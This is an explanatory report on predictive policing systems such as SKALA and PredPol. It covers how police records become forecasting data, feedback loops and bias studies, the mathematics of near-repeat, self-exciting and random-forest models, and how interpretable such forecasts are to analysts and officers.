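# Crime forecasting algorithms: whether they can be interpreted, and how police officers read and act on them

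## What crime forecasts are and who uses them

A crime forecast is a statistical estimate of where or when crime is more likely, or who is more likely to be involved in it. Police forces calculate these estimates from their own records, often combined with housing and population data, and use them to decide where to send patrols or which people to pay attention to. Most writers call this practice predictive policing, a term that covers both the calculation and the police response. In the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the proceedings of an American workshop, Jerry Ratcliffe of Temple University calls the response the more essential of the two.

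The state criminal police office (Landeskriminalamt, or LKA) in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, runs a forecasting system named SKALA, short for a German phrase meaning roughly "system for crime analysis and anticipating the situation". At the start of each week, its model estimates the probability of burglary for individual residential quarters and marks the riskiest. In *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing*, Beer, Mindlin and colleagues describe how police use the forecasts, drawing on visits to three police departments in early 2025. Regional police agencies receive the forecasts on a shared platform. Analysts employed by each agency review them and pass them on to operational units. Superiors expect patrol officers to follow the indications, for example by patrolling the marked quarters more intensely.

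Information passes from the police record to the model, then to an analyst and finally to an officer. The record contains what the police wrote down about past burglaries. According to Polizei NRW's *Further strengthening of data analysis to combat residential burglary in NRW*, SKALA's data include the scene, the time and what the perpetrators did, and the software combines these with freely available information on buildings, social conditions and infrastructure. The model uses this data to calculate a probability of burglary for each quarter. The analyst and the officer then work with the forecast, and Beer and colleagues point out that difficulties in understanding it can arise at every step.

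A mark on the map means that a quarter has a higher risk of burglary than others in the same police district, though a burglary there may still be unlikely. LKA NRW's *Abschlussbericht Projekt SKALA* (2018) reports that during SKALA's pilot phase, the office marked only about 1.5 percent of the quarters in each district, and burglary was often three to four times as likely there as in the rest. If, hypothetically, 1 percent of ordinary quarters had a burglary in a given week, a marked quarter at four times that risk would have a 4 percent chance. An officer who patrolled one such quarter each week would find that no burglary happened there in about 24 weeks out of 25, even if the forecast worked as intended.

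The size of the areas is also a compromise. Polizei NRW's *Evaluationsbericht SKALA Kurzfassung* (2018) explains that the project weighed the need for high probabilities against the need for areas large enough to police effectively. A ministerial paper to the Landtag NRW, the state parliament, describes district police as including the forecasts in their own assessment of the situation and considering them when they plan deployments. A marked area is therefore not an order, and the district office has room for judgment. The officers sent out also have discretion, meaning the lawful freedom to choose whether and how to act.

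### Places and people

SKALA produces place-based forecasts, which mark areas (usually grid cells or residential quarters) for a set period. A person-based score is a number or category that estimates a named person's risk of offending or becoming a victim. Allen's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Surrey, *To police the future, from data to deployment*, makes the same distinction, using the terms "spatiotemporal" and "behavioural".

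The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* uses a finer classification from a 2013 guide by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. RAND distinguished between methods that predict where and when crimes will occur, who will offend, who will become a victim, and who committed past crimes. Jillian Snider, who wrote the R Street overview, remarks that the last type is more an investigative aid than a forecast.

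Kilis, Gundhus and Galis explain in *Prediction*, a 2025 handbook chapter, that forecasts about places build on assumptions about an environment and its vulnerabilities, while predictions about people look for patterns of behaviour characteristic of a group. A person can therefore receive a high score largely for resembling others. An error in a place forecast sends a patrol car to an area that did not need it and may lead police to stop more of the people who live there, while an error in a person's score stays attached to a named individual.

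Place-based and person-based forecasts differ in what the system produces, but a place-based system can still use data about people. The Dutch Crime Anticipation System, for instance, marks squares on a map, yet its inputs have included the number of suspects living in an area and the distance to the nearest known burglar. In *Predictive Policing*, a lecture on the SKALA project, Bode (2020) states that the method cannot predict why and when a particular offender will commit a burglary, and that its makers did not intend it to.

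### What it means to understand a forecast

Interpretability is the degree to which a particular reader can understand how a model reaches its outputs, so a model that is clear to the statistician who built it may be opaque to a patrol sergeant. Transparency is the disclosure of a system's data, code, rules or performance, whether or not readers understand what is disclosed. An explanation is a statement of why the system produced one particular output, such as why it marked one city quarter this Monday.

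SKALA shows how far these can drift apart. In 2018 LKA NRW described its calculation models as transparent and traceable in detail. In 2025 the forecasts still reached the districts without any explanation tool, and when Beer and colleagues tried one out with four analysts, compliance rules kept the research team from the model itself, so they trained a substitute on its past outputs. Both accounts can be true. The people who build a model may be able to trace every step of it while an analyst who receives the weekly map cannot, and an outside researcher may not be allowed to look. (The models may also have changed in the seven years between.)

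How difficult a forecast is to interpret depends partly on how the model was built. Kilis and colleagues contrast forecasts based on criminological theory with forecasts from machine learning, in which software finds patterns in historical data with little direct input from theory. Theory-driven forecasts tend to be easier to understand, at least for a criminologist. For example, a patrol officer can compare the idea that one burglary raises the risk of another nearby soon afterwards with experience. A pattern across a hundred statistical variables can't be stated that briefly. Kilis and colleagues caution that the distinction is not strict, because analysts sometimes add theoretical assumptions to a machine-learning model by hand, and descriptions of the technology tend to play down this human input.

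Three questions need separate answers. Can anyone with full access and enough time follow how the model gets from the records to its output? Does the analyst or officer who receives the forecast understand it? Does understanding it change what that person does?

Even if a forecasting model can be interpreted, police may not understand its output or act on it. The Dutch system used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that any statistician can interpret, but the police employees who had to interpret its maps complained that they could not tell which variables mattered most. Beer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which police officers tended to accept recommendations that matched their intuition and were unlikely to change their minds when a recommendation went against it, even when given an explanation.

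### How the software spread, and where police dropped it

Police predicted crime long before they had software to do it. Ratcliffe reminded the workshop that a sergeant used to send extra officers wherever he thought trouble was likely, with his own biases and no transparency, and argued that algorithms can fairly be compared only with that practice. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, dated the idea of using algorithms to around 2009. According to Snider, the push came from William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department, who worked with federal officials on forecasting in the late 2000s. The National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, paid seven police agencies to develop models in 2009, and two years later it backed implementations in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana.

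PredPol, the product that made the field famous, dates from 2011. It fits Ferguson's description of a tool inspired by seismology, which treated certain property crimes as contagious. These crimes had "aftershocks" close to the original offence in time and place, either because the same group struck again or because the spot remained vulnerable. The tool used calls to the police and the type, time and place of crimes, but not arrests. Officers received maps with 500-by-500-foot squares and advice to patrol them or park a car there, and the software could record how long they stayed.

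Other early American tools used forecasts for different purposes. A "patrol management system" added seasons, weekdays, holidays and sporting events to the crime data, and showed officers which types of crime to expect in each colour-coded zone. Another tool identified places where several physical risks overlap, such as petrol stations that stay open late and draw crowds, and proposed changes to the surroundings. Its output included the reasons for each forecast, because a department needs to know what makes a place risky before changing it.

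In the Netherlands, a data scientist who had come to the police from marketing developed the Crime Anticipation System, inspired by PredPol. The Dutch police introduced it in one district in 2013. More than 90 stations were using it by the end of 2017, and it later reached nearly all of the country's 168 stations.

German forces began testing forecasting methods around 2014, with systems that included PRECOBS and KrimPro. North Rhine-Westphalia chose to build its own. Its state criminal police office, LKA NRW, was sceptical of what software vendors promised. It also objected to data mining without theory, because mathematics alone cannot tell a causal connection from a meaningless coincidence, so its researchers started from hypotheses in criminology. The project began in Duisburg and Cologne in February 2015 and grew to six police districts in 2017. It became permanent in 2019, and Polizei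 NRW announced forecasts for every district in the state from the start of 2021. Egbert and Krasmann (2019), in *Predictive Policing*, a research report on the German systems, saw the field moving the other way, towards more complex methods that rely less on theory and more on data.

By then some American departments were dropping these tools. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, another early user in California, banned predictive policing the same year. According to Ferguson, critics of the early tools feared that forecasts would justify over-policing of disadvantaged areas, divert money from supporting communities to watching them, shift attention towards the crimes that are easiest to measure, and provide a pretext for stops. He told the workshop that many of the initial programmes had ended or changed their design, but that predictive analytics are now a common part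 of everyday police systems. If he is right, judging by the number of departments that cancelled a branded product will understate how much forecasting police still do.

### Where use stands in late 2026

Police still use crime forecasts, under a variety of names. SKALA was in weekly use when Beer and colleagues visited in early 2025. A new trial began in Florida in February 2026, when the University of South Florida (USF) announced a pilot with the Sarasota Police Department. Researchers in criminology and computing trained the tool on ten years of local crime data to predict where crimes are likely to occur, and the department's leadership used the forecasts for a month to deploy officers. The forecasts go straight to the chief and deputy chief, so they pass through fewer steps than in Germany. After the pilot, USF announced a second field experiment for autumn 2026, an extension to the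 locations of juvenile crime, and a successor model that would also use street-level and satellite images.

Crime forecasting is not among the first-year priorities of PoliceAI, Britain's new national centre serving the police forces of England and Wales. The UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* announced the centre's launch on 10 June 2026, with £75 million over three years. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a factsheet from the day before the launch, lists the priorities for the first year: assistants for case files and for disclosing evidence, checks on crime data, rapid analysis of video and digital media, transcription and translation, and work on retail crime and tool theft. Forecasting could become a priority later, because the centre will set new priorities each year in talks with chief constables. The chief officer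 of each force still decides whether to use a given tool.

Individual British forces are acting without waiting for national bodies. *Police.AI*, a 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, describes predictive analytics as a rapidly expanding use of AI that several forces have already adopted. Its examples include managing the risk of domestic abuse, which may well involve scoring people, and forecasting demand, which can mean little more than estimating how many calls will come in. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* also lists predictive analytics as a key use. In that article, the head of the College of Policing, which now hosts PoliceAI, says roughly 100 AI-related projects are being evaluated.

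Person-based methods are reportedly also used outside ordinary police departments. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page summarised a 404 Media investigation into the US Border Patrol. According to that investigation, secretive "predictive policing units" analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass names or leads to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. The details are uncertain because this account is second-hand and the agency does not publicise the practice.

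Nobody seems to have a firm count of the police forces that forecast crime. In *Police use of AI*, written for the campaign group Liberty, Cardoso (2026) cites a map of more than 70 AI tools in use across England and Wales, but that figure covers all kinds of AI, including facial recognition. The UK government has promised a public register of police AI tools, with a first version by autumn 2026. It is meant to explain what each tool does, why a force uses it, and what the force has done about the risks.

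## How police records become forecasting data

Suppose a family comes home on a Sunday evening after a weekend away and finds the balcony door forced open and jewellery missing. This burglary can affect a forecast only after it is recorded in a police database with a category, a place and a time. Several people make decisions before that happens, and an analyst who opens the dataset months later cannot see most of those decisions.

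### From the balcony door to the dataset

The first two steps depend on the victim, who has to notice the break-in and then think it worth calling the police. Noticing is nearly certain in a flat where people live, but much less so in a garage or a holiday home. The database doesn't distinguish streets without crime from streets where nobody reports it. *Human in the Loop*, a doctoral dissertation on algorithms in American policing (Isaac, 2018), cites an analysis by Baumer and Lauritsen of victim surveys from 1973 to 2005. The analysis found that victims had told the police about only 32 percent of property crimes and 40 percent of nonlethal violent incidents, and that non-white victims were much less likely than white ones to report.

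Policing also affects how often people report crimes. In research that Isaac reviews, Levitt found that a 10 percent increase in officers per head was associated with a rise of about 1.5 percent in the reporting rate for household larceny. Desmond and colleagues estimated that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers in the city beat a man named Frank Jude. So even a record consisting only of victims' reports partly reflects earlier policing.

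The officer who answers a call decides whether to write a formal report and what to put in it. *Who connects the dots?* (Kaufmann, 2019) examines this stage as part of tracing how a forecasting algorithm comes about. Kaufmann studied seven software models and interviewed 11 people, including developers, programmers and police staff. She relied on their accounts because observing the software in use would have meant travelling to at least five countries. One interviewee said the program uses only incidents with a formal report, so it leaves out anything an officer learns while chatting to a woman on her front steps. Another, a police officer, said that about 20 percent of police register 80 percent of the information in the database.

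If that figure is right, an officer in the most active fifth enters on average 16 times as much data as one outside it, and some patterns in the data will come from the beats and habits of that minority. But the figure is one officer's estimate, and Kaufmann reports no count to check it against. It also can't be checked in a dataset that leaves out who made each entry.

Next the officer classifies the offence. Simon Egbert and Matthias Leese studied this in 11 police departments in Germany and Switzerland between 2016 and 2019, most of which used PRECOBS, a commercial burglary forecasting program. They conducted 62 interviews with police and software firms and observed the people who operated the software. Some departments had redesigned the input screens on officers' devices so that nobody could submit a report with a mandatory field empty. This made the data complete but not necessarily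 correct. An officer who can't remember the code for residential burglary and has no time to look it up may enter the general code for larceny. One interviewee described 50 cases whose categories pointed to residential burglary, of which perhaps 17 were. To find out which, an analyst has to read the officer's free-text description, because the codes alone may not distinguish an intruder who kicked in the door from a brother who smashed a piggy bank. PRECOBS, however, works mainly from a few standard fields, such as the type of housing, the method and what was stolen.

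The officer also enters a place and a time. A burgled flat has an address, which software can turn into map coordinates. If a phone is stolen along a bus route, the officer has to choose a point, which later looks as exact as any other. The time of the burglary is harder to record than its place if the family knows only that it happened between Friday and Sunday. An investigator may later narrow this to a few hours, but an analyst complained to researchers on Egbert and Leese's project that colleagues often left the entry in the central system as "weekend". If someone does enter an hour, a later reader may not know whether a witness supplied it or an officer guessed.

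Corrections then continue for days. In one department, officers produced most burglary reports between four in the afternoon and two in the morning, when a single supervisor was responsible for checking them and rarely had time. Proper quality control began with the day shift at seven and usually ended by half past nine. Investigators added the list of stolen goods after that. Cases could also change category, for example from residential burglary to property damage, when new information arrived. Because of shift work, this could take three days, and the analyst then had to reconsider whether the area was still at risk.

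This creates a conflict between accuracy and speed. PRECOBS forecasts repeat burglaries within days of the first, so if analysts wait for the final version of the file, the forecast may arrive after the series is over. Egbert and Leese's fieldwork suggests that police may prefer a slightly inaccurate forecast to none at all. An analyst who runs the same model on Monday and again on Thursday may therefore get different forecasts from the same weekend's crimes. Unless the department keeps the earlier versions of its data, nobody can later reconstruct why the police went to a particular street on Monday night.

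Developers make the remaining decisions, often together with the police who commission the software. They remove what they regard as errors, and one of Kaufmann's interviewees said that his organisation had no procedure for deciding which data to keep, so people did it by hand. Developers disagree about how much data to include. Some told Kaufmann that data collection should be "greedy", and one thought that purchases of headache medicine might be relevant, although he added that most countries don't register them and probably shouldn't. Others use only the type, place and time of each crime. The finished dataset doesn't show which rows and variables were dropped.

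Some of this loss is avoidable. Kaufmann describes police who required officers to write a short explanation of why something was suspicious, because colleagues could not tell from the data alone. But the explanation helps only if someone reads it, and a model built on numerical fields will normally leave it out.

### Who makes a forecast?

The victim, the officer, the quality controller, the developer and the people who designed the input screen have all affected how the burglary enters the calculation. Co-construction is the thesis that data, software and people jointly produce a forecast. Kaufmann used the term in the title of a 2018 chapter, which also discussed the effects on police thinking.

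The weak form of the thesis is that human choices shape a forecast before the calculation begins, so the forecast can't be neutral mathematics even if the arithmetic is correct. The evidence for this is strong, and the burglary codes alone would be enough to establish it.

Kaufmann's chapter takes the strong view that agency, the capacity to act, belongs to the whole network of people and things. She draws on actor-network theory, an approach associated with the French sociologist Bruno Latour, in which an object counts as a participant if it changes what others do. For example, a form with no space for a certain fact keeps that fact out of the data, and an algorithm may discard a variable that a criminologist would have kept. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether the officer or the algorithm found the pattern. *The Making of Crime Predictions*, a study of a crime-risk app developed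 by a think tank in Rio de Janeiro, also draws on Latour and traces how crime data is translated, step by step, into risk scores.

The strong form could make it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose that several miscoded larcenies look like a series of burglaries, and police spend a week stopping people in a street where no burglar has been. Under the weak form, we can question the officer who chose the wrong code, the designer who put the right one deep inside a long menu, the supervisor who didn't check, and the commander who used the forecast anyway. The strong form adds the menu, the database and the algorithm, which can't answer a complaint or pay compensation. If responsibility were divided in proportion to agency, some of it would fall on these objects, and the people involved would bear less.

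People in this field already pass responsibility to one another. One of Kaufmann's developers said he could adjust data and algorithms to treat groups more equally, with some loss of accuracy, but that the decision belonged to policy makers. *The Numbers Tell the Story* (Kim, 2019), a bachelor's thesis based on interviews with data scientists in Chicago, found that they considered their tools neutral and held police officers solely responsible for biased outcomes. An officer could respond that he was only following the map.

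The strong form does not really support this kind of excuse. Kaufmann leaves open whether algorithms have awareness or intentions, so agency in her sense is only the capacity to make a difference, which a locked door also has. Responsibility normally depends on whether a person could have known about the problem and had the authority to change it. It becomes harder to assign only if someone confuses it with agency in Kaufmann's sense. The strong form even weakens the excuse, because it implies that nobody's contribution is purely technical. But it provides no rule for dividing blame, and the weak form is more useful for that because it ties each decision to a person.

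Police data can get worse even when everyone does their job properly, through a feedback loop in which forecasts direct patrols, patrols produce records, and those records shape later forecasts. A list of individual decisions is then less helpful for assigning responsibility, which lies mainly with whoever set up the system and could change it.

### How a feedback loop works

In a hypothetical example, areas A and B have the same amount of crime, but the police have 60 records from A and 40 from B. They send their only patrol to the area with more records, where it finds and records two offences a day. After 30 days, the police have 120 records from A and still 40 from B. A's share of the records has grown from 60 to 75 percent, although crime in the two areas is still equal.

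If instead the new records come only from victims, who report five offences a day in each area, the totals after 30 days are 210 for A and 190 for B. A's share has fallen to 52.5 percent and is moving gradually toward 50. With both sources together, the totals are 270 and 190. A then receives seven of every twelve new records, so its share will settle at about 58 percent instead of falling to 50.

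The feedback loop therefore matters more for some crimes than for others. Police usually learn of a burglary from the victim, but they find most drug possession by looking for it. Isaac cites research by Golub and colleagues on New York, where arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their strategy. The predictions of a model trained on those arrests would depend heavily on that strategy.

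### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested the idea with drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them.

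Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It mostly selected places that the records already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, though estimated drug use was similar across racial groups. This result did not require feedback, because the algorithm reproduced a pattern already in the data. In Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, Lum says there was nothing wrong with the algorithm itself.

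A second simulation modeled the feedback loop by adding 20 percent to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police and including these extra crimes in the next day's data. The gap between predicted crime in targeted and untargeted places grew over time. The 20 percent was an assumption, so the simulation shows how a loop could develop but doesn't measure one in Oakland.

PredPol objected to the study's use of drug crime. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic, in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that the company did not predict drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Isaac answers in his dissertation that he and Lum chose drug crime because the health survey offered an independent comparison, and that police departments were interested in forecasting it. He also cites emails from 2012 and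 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict for San Francisco's police. That is a fair answer about the market for drug-crime forecasts, but MacDonald's objection still means that the Oakland result can't simply be applied to burglary.

The company's founders also did their own research, which The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, later summarised. They found that the arrest rate for people of colour in Los Angeles was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the places to patrol. This is relevant to a department deciding whether to replace its analysts, but both methods could share the same bias. A 2018 study led by one of the founders estimated that the software would have exposed Latino residents of Indianapolis to two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The researchers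 found a way to reduce the disparity, but it made the forecasts somewhat less accurate. PredPol did not adopt it, and MacDonald argued that it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

### Can victims' reports stop the loop?

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically what happens when a department uses both kinds of record. Their model represents past records as balls in an urn, red for area A and black for area B. Every day an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

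Suppose first that crime is equal in both areas and the only records are the officer's discoveries. The long-run share of red balls is then random, and its distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn contained at the start. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the share will most likely end up between 50 and 70 percent. The records do not become concentrated in one area, as they did when the patrol always went to the area with more records, but nothing in them would lead the police back to an even split.

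The result is much worse if crime rates differ even slightly. With rates of 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, B should receive about 52 percent of the patrols, but the officer eventually goes only to B. To see why, let *x* be A's share of the balls. The expected change in *x* is proportional to the difference between the two crime rates multiplied by *x*(1 − *x*), which is zero only when all the balls are one colour.

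Victims' reports greatly reduce this error if reports from both areas reflect the true crime rates. If the model gives reports and discoveries equal weight, B's share is about 54 percent under the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive. They also compared two areas from the Oakland data, the one with the most police records and one chosen at random. Based on estimated drug use, the first should receive 61 percent of patrols. It received all of them in a simulation that used only discoveries. With both kinds of record, the formula gives it about 66 percent, so a small error remains. Ensign and colleagues suspect that the result would be worse in practice because they assume accurate reporting, and the surveys and the Milwaukee case support that suspicion.

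One proposed correction leaves the forecasting program unchanged but removes some of the crimes police discover from its training data, with a larger share removed where police are more likely to be. If officers spend 90 percent of their time in area A and 10 percent in area B, the department drops 90 percent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 percent of those they discover in B, but keeps victims' reports. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, this brought the forecasts close to the correct ratio of crime between areas, though they remained noisy. A department can do this only if its records show how the police learned of each offence and where they were patrolling. The correction may also fail if victims' reports are skewed.

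### What PredPol forecast in practice

In 2021, The Markup published the first independent analysis of actual PredPol forecasts, which reporters at Gizmodo, another news site, had found in unprotected online storage. The Markup compared 5.9 million forecasts for 38 American cities and counties between February 2018 and January 2021 with census data for block groups, which are areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people.

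In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted block groups had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 27, they had a higher proportion of low-income households. In 28, white residents were over-represented in the least-targeted block groups. The correlations were weak, however. The median correlation between the number of forecasts and a group's proportion of residents was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for white residents. In some places that didn't fit the pattern, many forecasts were for shopping-centre car parks, and the analysis had to attribute these to the people living nearby.

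MacDonald replied that the data were incomplete and contained errors. One department had created too many shifts and so received duplicate forecasts, and at least 20 had "zombie reports", which the company generated for internal tests after a customer had left. The Markup had already removed forecasts dated outside each department's use of the software. It kept the duplicates because the police had received them. On the disparities, MacDonald said that the software has no information about who lives in an area, and that some areas received more forecasts because their residents reported more crime.

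The analysis can't show whether he was right about reporting, because it has no measure of crime independent of the police. If non-white victims report less often, as Baumer and Lauritsen found nationally, victims' reports could even understate crime in some of the most-targeted areas. Some of the data, though, clearly depended on officers' discretion. PredPol told customers to leave out offences of that kind, such as drug crimes, yet it produced nearly 9,600 drug-related forecasts for Piscataway, New Jersey. MacDonald said that police agencies make their own decisions about how to use the software.

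The analysis also does not show that the forecasts started a feedback loop, which would require officers to act on them. The Markup found no strong correlation between forecasts and arrests in the departments that supplied arrest data. Nearly all departments refused to disclose how officers had responded to the forecasts. Plainfield, New Jersey, one of the two that released anything, recorded responses to less than 2 percent of its forecasts. The Markup could not tell how much of this low rate was due to officers ignoring forecasts and how much to officers not recording their responses.

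## How forecasts are calculated and what can be understood

Once police and developers have chosen the data, software turns a list of past crimes into a ranking of places for the next shift, week or month. Four methods show the range of approaches: near-repeat rules, self-exciting point processes, risk terrain modelling and random forests. They need different data, and some are far easier for a person to follow than others.

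### From a simple rule to a random forest

The simplest forecasting method is a near-repeat rule, which relies on the pattern that one burglary briefly raises the risk of another at the same address or nearby. Burglars' habits may partly explain this pattern. In *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation*, the sociologist Benbouzid cites surveys in which burglars said they regularly went back to a house that had been easy to enter if they hadn't been able to take everything the first time.

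PRECOBS, the commercial program used by the German and Swiss departments, follows this pattern and takes a few standard fields from each burglary report as input. For example, if a burglar forced a door or window and took cash or jewellery, a rule of this type might mark everything within 400 metres for the next seven days (the numbers are invented). The output is an alert, and anybody who knows the rule can reproduce it with a map and a pair of compasses. But the rule ignores everything older than seven days, so a street with a burglary every month is unmarked for about three weeks out of four.

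A self-exciting point process keeps the short-term effect and adds a long-term level of risk for each place. PredPol's aftershock model is one, and its only input is the type, time and place of recorded crimes. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the formula for a single grid cell:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λ(t), or lambda, is the intensity, meaning the number of crimes per day that the model expects in this cell at time t.
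- μ, or mu, is the background rate, the number per day that it would expect if nothing had happened there recently.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier crime in the same cell, so t − tᵢ is the number of days since then. Σ means that the software adds up the term for all earlier crimes.
- θ, or theta, is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly sets off.
- ω, or omega, determines how fast this effect fades. The exponential function, exp, makes it shrink by the same proportion every day.

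In an invented example, θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1 per day. A new burglary immediately adds θω = 0.03 to the cell's score, and about half of that is gone after a week. Cell A has a background rate of 0.02 and had a burglary yesterday, which now adds 0.03 × exp(−0.1), or about 0.027, so A scores about 0.047. Cell B has a background rate of 0.05 and no recent burglary, so it scores 0.05 and ranks higher. One burglary can never lift A above B, because even immediately afterwards A's score only reaches 0.05. An officer who took the report in A yesterday may well find it odd that today's map marks B.

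If A had another burglary three days ago, that burglary adds 0.03 × exp(−0.3), or about 0.022, and raises A's score to about 0.069. A now ranks above B and will for about five days if there are no more burglaries. The chance of a burglary in A today is still only about 7 percent, so a daily patrol of a cell with this score would find none on about 14 days out of 15.

The software estimates μ, θ and ω from the past year's records. It starts with a guess and calculates, for each crime, the probability that it belongs to the background and the probability that each earlier crime set it off. If a third burglary happened in A today, the probabilities would be 29 percent for the background, 39 percent for yesterday's burglary and 32 percent for the one before. The software then uses these probabilities to correct its guess. The new θ, for example, is the average probability that a crime was set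 off by an earlier one. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Nobody checks whether the same burglar was involved, so θ describes a pattern in timing and might be much the same if a broken street lamp had attracted several unconnected thieves. Ensign and colleagues point out that the formula forecasts where police will record incidents, since police records are its only information about crime.

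In PredPol's version, a burglary affects only its own cell, so one ten metres outside a cell adds nothing to that cell's forecast. Other versions let the effect spread. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) describes one in which it fades with distance as well as time, and *Optimal Intervention for Self-triggering Spatial Networks with Application to Urban Crime Analytics* (2025) fits a similar model to crime data from Los Angeles. The review also shows how the simpler methods are related. Removing θ from the model leaves a map of fixed hotspots, and removing the background leaves a near-repeat method. George Mohler, the mathematician behind PredPol's model, tested the combination on historical records in 2014 and found that it forecast crime better than either part alone.

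Risk terrain modelling uses the locations of places such as shops, bars and abandoned plots, along with past crimes. The software fits a regression, a formula that gives each type of place a weight, and penalises every weight so that types of place that barely improve the fit drop out. It then produces a risk score for each cell and a list of the places that raise it. Two cells with the same features get the same score, even if one had three burglaries last week.

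A random forest can combine all of these inputs. It consists of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question in one tree might be whether there was a burglary within 400 metres last week, followed by whether most of the buildings are detached houses and then whether a motorway junction is nearby. Each tree is trained on a random sample of past cases, and each question is chosen from a random selection of variables, so the trees make different mistakes. The forest averages their answers into a probability. This method suits a system such as SKALA, which mixes police, housing and social data. *From Data to Action* (Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana, 2026) reviews a 2021 comparison by Wheeler and Steenbeek in which a random forest outperformed both risk terrain modelling and a type of heat map.

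### What there is to understand

A person can try to understand a forecasting system at four levels: the rule, the fitted weights, the single forecast and the design choices.

The rule is the general procedure for calculating a forecast, and each of the four methods has a rule that can be described in a paragraph. The rule for a near-repeat program also includes the idea about burglary on which the forecast is based. The rule for a random forest is to grow decision trees and average their results, which would be the same if the software were forecasting loan defaults.

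The same rule can behave differently depending on its fitted weights, which the software derives from a particular city's records. PredPol advertised its product as "More Than a Hotspot Tool" because of the aftershock term. Benbouzid asked David Marsan, the French seismologist whose method had inspired PredPol's, to run his own algorithm on open crime data from Chicago. In Marsan's best model, contagion explained only 1.7 percent of later events, and he doubted that the method could do better than a simple hotspot map.

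Mohler replied that the corresponding figure in his work ranged from 0 to 0.5, depending on the city and the type of crime. He also suspected that Marsan's model, with more than 30 parameters, fitted chance patterns in the data. Both may be right, since Mohler's range includes Marsan's result. If θ were 0.017 in the worked example, cell A would score only 0.023 after its two burglaries, and the map would hardly differ from a ranking of last year's totals. A police department that knows the formula but not its own θ can't tell whether the software it bought adds much to such a ranking.

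A single forecast from a self-exciting model is easy to explain. Cell A's 0.069 is the sum of 0.020 for the place, 0.027 for yesterday's burglary and 0.022 for the earlier one. In a forest of 500 trees, the same quarter takes 500 different routes, and estimating how much each variable contributed requires additional software. Mohler and colleagues used a self-exciting model in their Los Angeles trials, but the officers received a printed map with boxes and a list of the nearest cross streets, without the scores or their parts.

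Understanding the design choices requires no mathematics. Mohler and colleagues used cells of 150 by 150 metres because that was the size of a city block in Foothill, a police division in Los Angeles. They kept the same size everywhere, including two divisions in Kent, England. They acknowledge that they chose the 365 days of data subjectively, though other studies of hotspots use one or two years. The software marked the top 20 cells for each 12-hour shift. The twenty-first cell stayed blank even if its score was almost the same as the twentieth's. The map also showed 20 boxes on very quiet days, so an officer couldn't tell from it whether the overall risk was high or low. A town councillor who had been told about these choices could discuss them with a police chief more easily than the value of ω.

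### Secrecy and complexity

People who call an algorithm a black box may mean that a company keeps it secret or that it is too complex for anyone to follow. Benbouzid notes that both complaints are common. Disclosing the algorithm solves the first problem, but the second requires a simpler model or a good way to explain the existing one.

PredPol's founders published its fairly simple formula in an academic journal, but the company kept the source code as a trade secret. Benbouzid's *Who Benefits from the Crime?* describes how CORTECS, a French research collective, could not test the software directly, so it compared the company's published scores with those of standard algorithms on data from Chicago and found them fairly close. Outsiders could understand the formula, but they could not see the fitted weights or any differences between the article and the product.

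CivicScape, an American competitor, by contrast published its source code and list of input variables in 2017. Ciston, Mann and colleagues (2025) read the code closely in *Can Open-Source Fix Predictive Policing?* They could see, for instance, how it processes complaints to Philadelphia's non-emergency telephone line about matters such as broken street lamps and abandoned cars, but not how the system arrived at its risk scores. CivicScape uses neural networks, whose many internal weights have no obvious meaning. The public version also came without the crime records used to train them, so readers could see how the training worked but not its results.

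One of Kaufmann's interviewees said that a published algorithm "wouldn't make any sense to the people reading it". This is a fair description of a neural network but not of PredPol's formula, which has three fitted quantities. It is also a weak argument against disclosure in general, because statisticians such as Marsan can read the algorithm and report what they find to everyone else. Ciston and colleagues want freedom of information law to cover the code of such systems. Based on their own case, the law would also have to cover the training data or the fitted model, and crime records contain personal details that police can't simply put online.

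### Does an understandable model forecast worse?

Complex models would be easier to accept if they produced much better forecasts. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana tested whether they do, using police data from Newark, New Jersey, for 2020 to 2023. They divided the city into cells 1,000 feet wide and used eight models to predict whether a cell would have at least one crime of a given type in a given month. They trained the models on 31,565 combinations of cell and month and tested them on another 7,891. The predictors included crime in and around the cell over the previous six months, census figures, nearby businesses and public places, and the weather.

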